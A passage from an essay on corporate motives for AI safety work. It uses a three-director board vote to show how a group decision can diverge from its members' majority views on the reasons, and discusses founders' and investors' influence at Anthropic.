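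But companies profit only from the care that someone notices. Feinberg asks what would stop a child who behaves well only for reward from misbehaving when he is sure he won't be caught. An AI company might have a strong incentive to publish a thorough safety report but a weak one to investigate a fault that no evaluator has spotted. Motive matters most in such cases, and they are more common with AI models than with shop prices because customers can easily check whether a shop has overcharged them.

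### Whose motive

A company has no single mind in which to look for a motive. Suppose three directors vote on whether to delay a model, and each will vote for the delay if there is a good reason for it, either in safety or in business:

| | Does safety require a delay? | Would a delay be good for business? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | Yes | No | Delay |
| Investor | No | Yes | Delay |
| Engineer | No | No | Release |
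| Majority | No | No | Delay |

The board delays the model even though most of its members reject the safety reason and most reject the business reason. Philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have studied such cases, in which a group's decisions do not match its majority views about the reasons for them. The founder could truthfully tell recruits that the motive was safety, and the investor could truthfully tell shareholders that it was profit.

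Asking what would have changed the decision is more useful. The board would have voted two to one to release the model if either the founder's concern about safety or the investor's commercial reason had been absent. Both motives were therefore necessary, as they were for the company that valued a measure costing $100 million at $60 million for profit and $70 million for safety.

Investors complicate this further, because they decide which companies survive. Anthropic's founders may care about safety for its own sake and still have a company only because their concern proved profitable. As May explains, this would not make profit their real motive. People may want water only because the desire helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but they still want water, not descendants. Likewise, investors' reasons for funding a sincere founder do not change what the founder wants.

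The different motives matter most when they conflict, and the outcome then depends on who has power over the decision. Anthropic's founders can outvote its other shareholders if they agree among themselves, so their motives would count for more than investors' in a dispute over a long delay. But the founders cannot stop researchers who no longer believe in the company from leaving.
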